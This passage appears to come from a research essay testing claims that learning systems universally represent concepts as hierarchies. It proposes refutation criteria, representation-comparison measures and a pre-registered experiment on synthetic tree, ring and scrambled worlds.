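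Biologists have the same problem with related species, which may share a trait because they inherited it from one ancestor. Bosch and colleagues cite evidence that patterns of brain connectivity in animals follow the evolutionary tree, so adding a second monkey species to a study would add little evidence. They give photoreceptors as an example of stronger evidence, because these evolved several times independently, which suggests that similar needs can lead to similar solutions without a shared origin.

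The equivalent for artificial systems would be learners that differ in more than size. Some could learn by evolutionary search or local rules such as Oja's. Others could learn through the non-human senses that Bosch and colleagues propose, or in simulated worlds that aren't designed around human categories. Where researchers know the process that produced the data, the reference tree should come from that process. Programs designed to build trees, such as decision trees, would not count as support.

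### What would refute each version

The versions of the claim differ so much in strength that no single result could refute them all. For each, the table gives a result that would refute it and the most likely excuse for rejecting that result:

| Claim | Refuting result | Excuse to rule out in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Many systems form hierarchies | Most positive findings disappear when researchers add proper controls | "The dendrogram still looks right" |
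| Conditional universality | A system learns hierarchical data well, but a tree fits its representations no better than it fits a control's | "The data were not hierarchical enough" |
| Unconditional universality | A system learns ring-structured data well and represents it as a ring | "Those items are not really concepts" |
| All systems reach the same hierarchy | Two systems learn the same domain well but consistently group its members differently | "One of them had not learned properly" |

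The months and modular addition examples are already strong evidence against the unconditional claim that all learning systems organise concepts into hierarchies. Anyone who objects that months and numbers aren't concepts would need a definition of "concept" that excludes them without mentioning trees.

Defenders of conditional universality could explain away any failure by saying that the data were not hierarchical enough. To prevent this, researchers would set a minimum degree of hierarchy before they train anything, measured from co-occurrence counts for text or singular values for a table of properties. For images, the safest course is to generate them from a known tree.

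Anyone who dismisses a counterexample because the system "had not learned well enough" needs to set a threshold for accuracy on new examples. Defenders of a shared hierarchy are especially likely to use this excuse. Bosch and colleagues describe a view they call the Anna Karenina scenario, in which all good systems are alike and any difference between two systems is an error in one of them. If disagreement alone shows that a system learned badly, no pair of systems could refute the claim that they share a hierarchy.

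The objection that the hierarchy is in another layer is harder to rule out, because it is sometimes true. A fair solution is to search for the best layer in one set of networks and then test only that layer in a new set.

The test also depends on what counts as a learning system. A nearest-neighbour program stores its training examples and gives each new example the label of the closest stored one. It can do well on new examples without building any representation of its own. Its stored examples may form a tree, but only because the inputs did. Defenders of conditional universality should decide before testing whether their claim covers such programs and whether a tree in the raw inputs is enough to satisfy it.

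Researchers comparing the hierarchies of two systems should compare distances between activations rather than individual features. McCann found that 98% of the autoencoder features in one transformer had a reasonable match in another that differed only in its training run. But an autoencoder trained on the first network reconstructed the second's activations worse than predicting their average would have. Rotating the activations fixed this, and rotation leaves the distances between them unchanged.

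The four-point sums provide a simple way to do that. In any group of four items, the pairing with the smallest sum shows which items belong together. For a dolphin, a shark, a cow and a trout, one system might pair the dolphin with the cow and another might pair it with the shark. Two systems would agree on about one third of groups by chance, and on all of them if their trees were identical. Systems that agree on "dog" but order the breeds differently would lose little on this measure, but more on the edit count that Schwalbe and colleagues used.

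### A design for a pre-registered test

Pre-registration means publishing the hypotheses, measures and thresholds before running an experiment. A test of the main claims could use three invented worlds, each with 32 items. Divide the items into two blocks of 16 and give each block a property. Do the same with four blocks of 8, eight of 4, sixteen of 2 and 32 of 1, which makes 62 properties. Repeating this four times gives 248 properties, of which every item has 20. The worlds differ only in where the blocks lie:

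- In the tree world, the blocks are the same in all four rounds, and small blocks fit inside large ones.
- In the ring world, the items form a circle and each block is a run of neighbours. The borders are staggered, so blocks overlap.
- In the scrambled world, every block is a random group.

This taxonomy has a matching ring, unlike the one that Sobotka and colleagues invented. The taxonomy and the ring have the same number of properties, the same number of items sharing each property and the same number of properties per item.

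The researchers would train four kinds of learner on each world: a shallow word-vector model, a small transformer that predicts the next token of sentences about the items, the same transformer trained to name an item from its properties, and a small network whose weights come from evolutionary search. They would run each kind 20 times in each world, producing 240 networks. Every run would use new made-up names, and the researchers would also measure an untrained copy of each network.

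A network counts as having learned the tree or ring world only if it correctly answers at least 90% of questions about facts left out of its training. These facts should concern blocks of four or more items, so that the network can infer them from related items. The equivalent test for the learner that names items is whether it can recognise an item from an incomplete list.

The researchers would then measure the distances between all 496 pairs of items, in a layer chosen from earlier pilot runs. They would fit the best tree and the best ring to 80% of the distances and predict the rest. The score for each form is

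E = 1 − (squared error of its predictions) / (squared error of guessing the average distance)

so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

Before any training, the researchers must check that the same procedure, applied to the property lists themselves, selects the tree for the tree world, the ring for the ring world and neither for the scrambled world. If it doesn't, they must change the worlds or the procedure. Passing this check rules out the later objection that the tree world was not hierarchical enough.

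Researchers should also check that each criterion can be failed. McCann set four thresholds in advance for his explanation of a transformer, then realised that three were bound to be met because he had built the explanation from the network he was testing. The network missed the one meaningful threshold by a factor of 1.74. Running the analysis on the untrained copies first would expose this kind of problem.

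The verdicts would follow fixed rules:

- Unconditional universality fails if any kind of learner passes the accuracy test in the ring world and the ring outscores the tree in at least 16 of its 20 runs. If the two forms were equally good, this would happen by luck about 0.6% of the time.
- Conditional universality gains support if, for every kind of learner that passes in the tree world, the tree's score is at least 0.3 above its average in the scrambled world in at least 16 runs. It fails if the margin is below 0.1 in at least 16 runs for any of them. Anything else is undecided.
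- The next-token transformer uses its tree if removing a direction found from eight items in one half of the tree lowers accuracy on that half's shared properties by at least 20 points for the other eight, and by no more than 5 points for items in the opposite half.

The learner that names items is the most likely to be a counterexample to conditional universality, because of neural collapse. The researchers should therefore measure it when it first passes the accuracy test and again after ten times as much training, and state in advance that they will judge the claim by the later measurement.

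Testing for a shared hierarchy requires a fourth world, because learners that recover the only tree available will agree automatically. In this world, two different trees would each determine half of the properties of the same 32 items, much as anatomy and habitat would put a dolphin in different groups. If two kinds of learner passed the accuracy test, but one favoured the first tree in at least 16 of 20 runs and the other favoured the second just as consistently, the claim that all systems reach the same hierarchy would be false.
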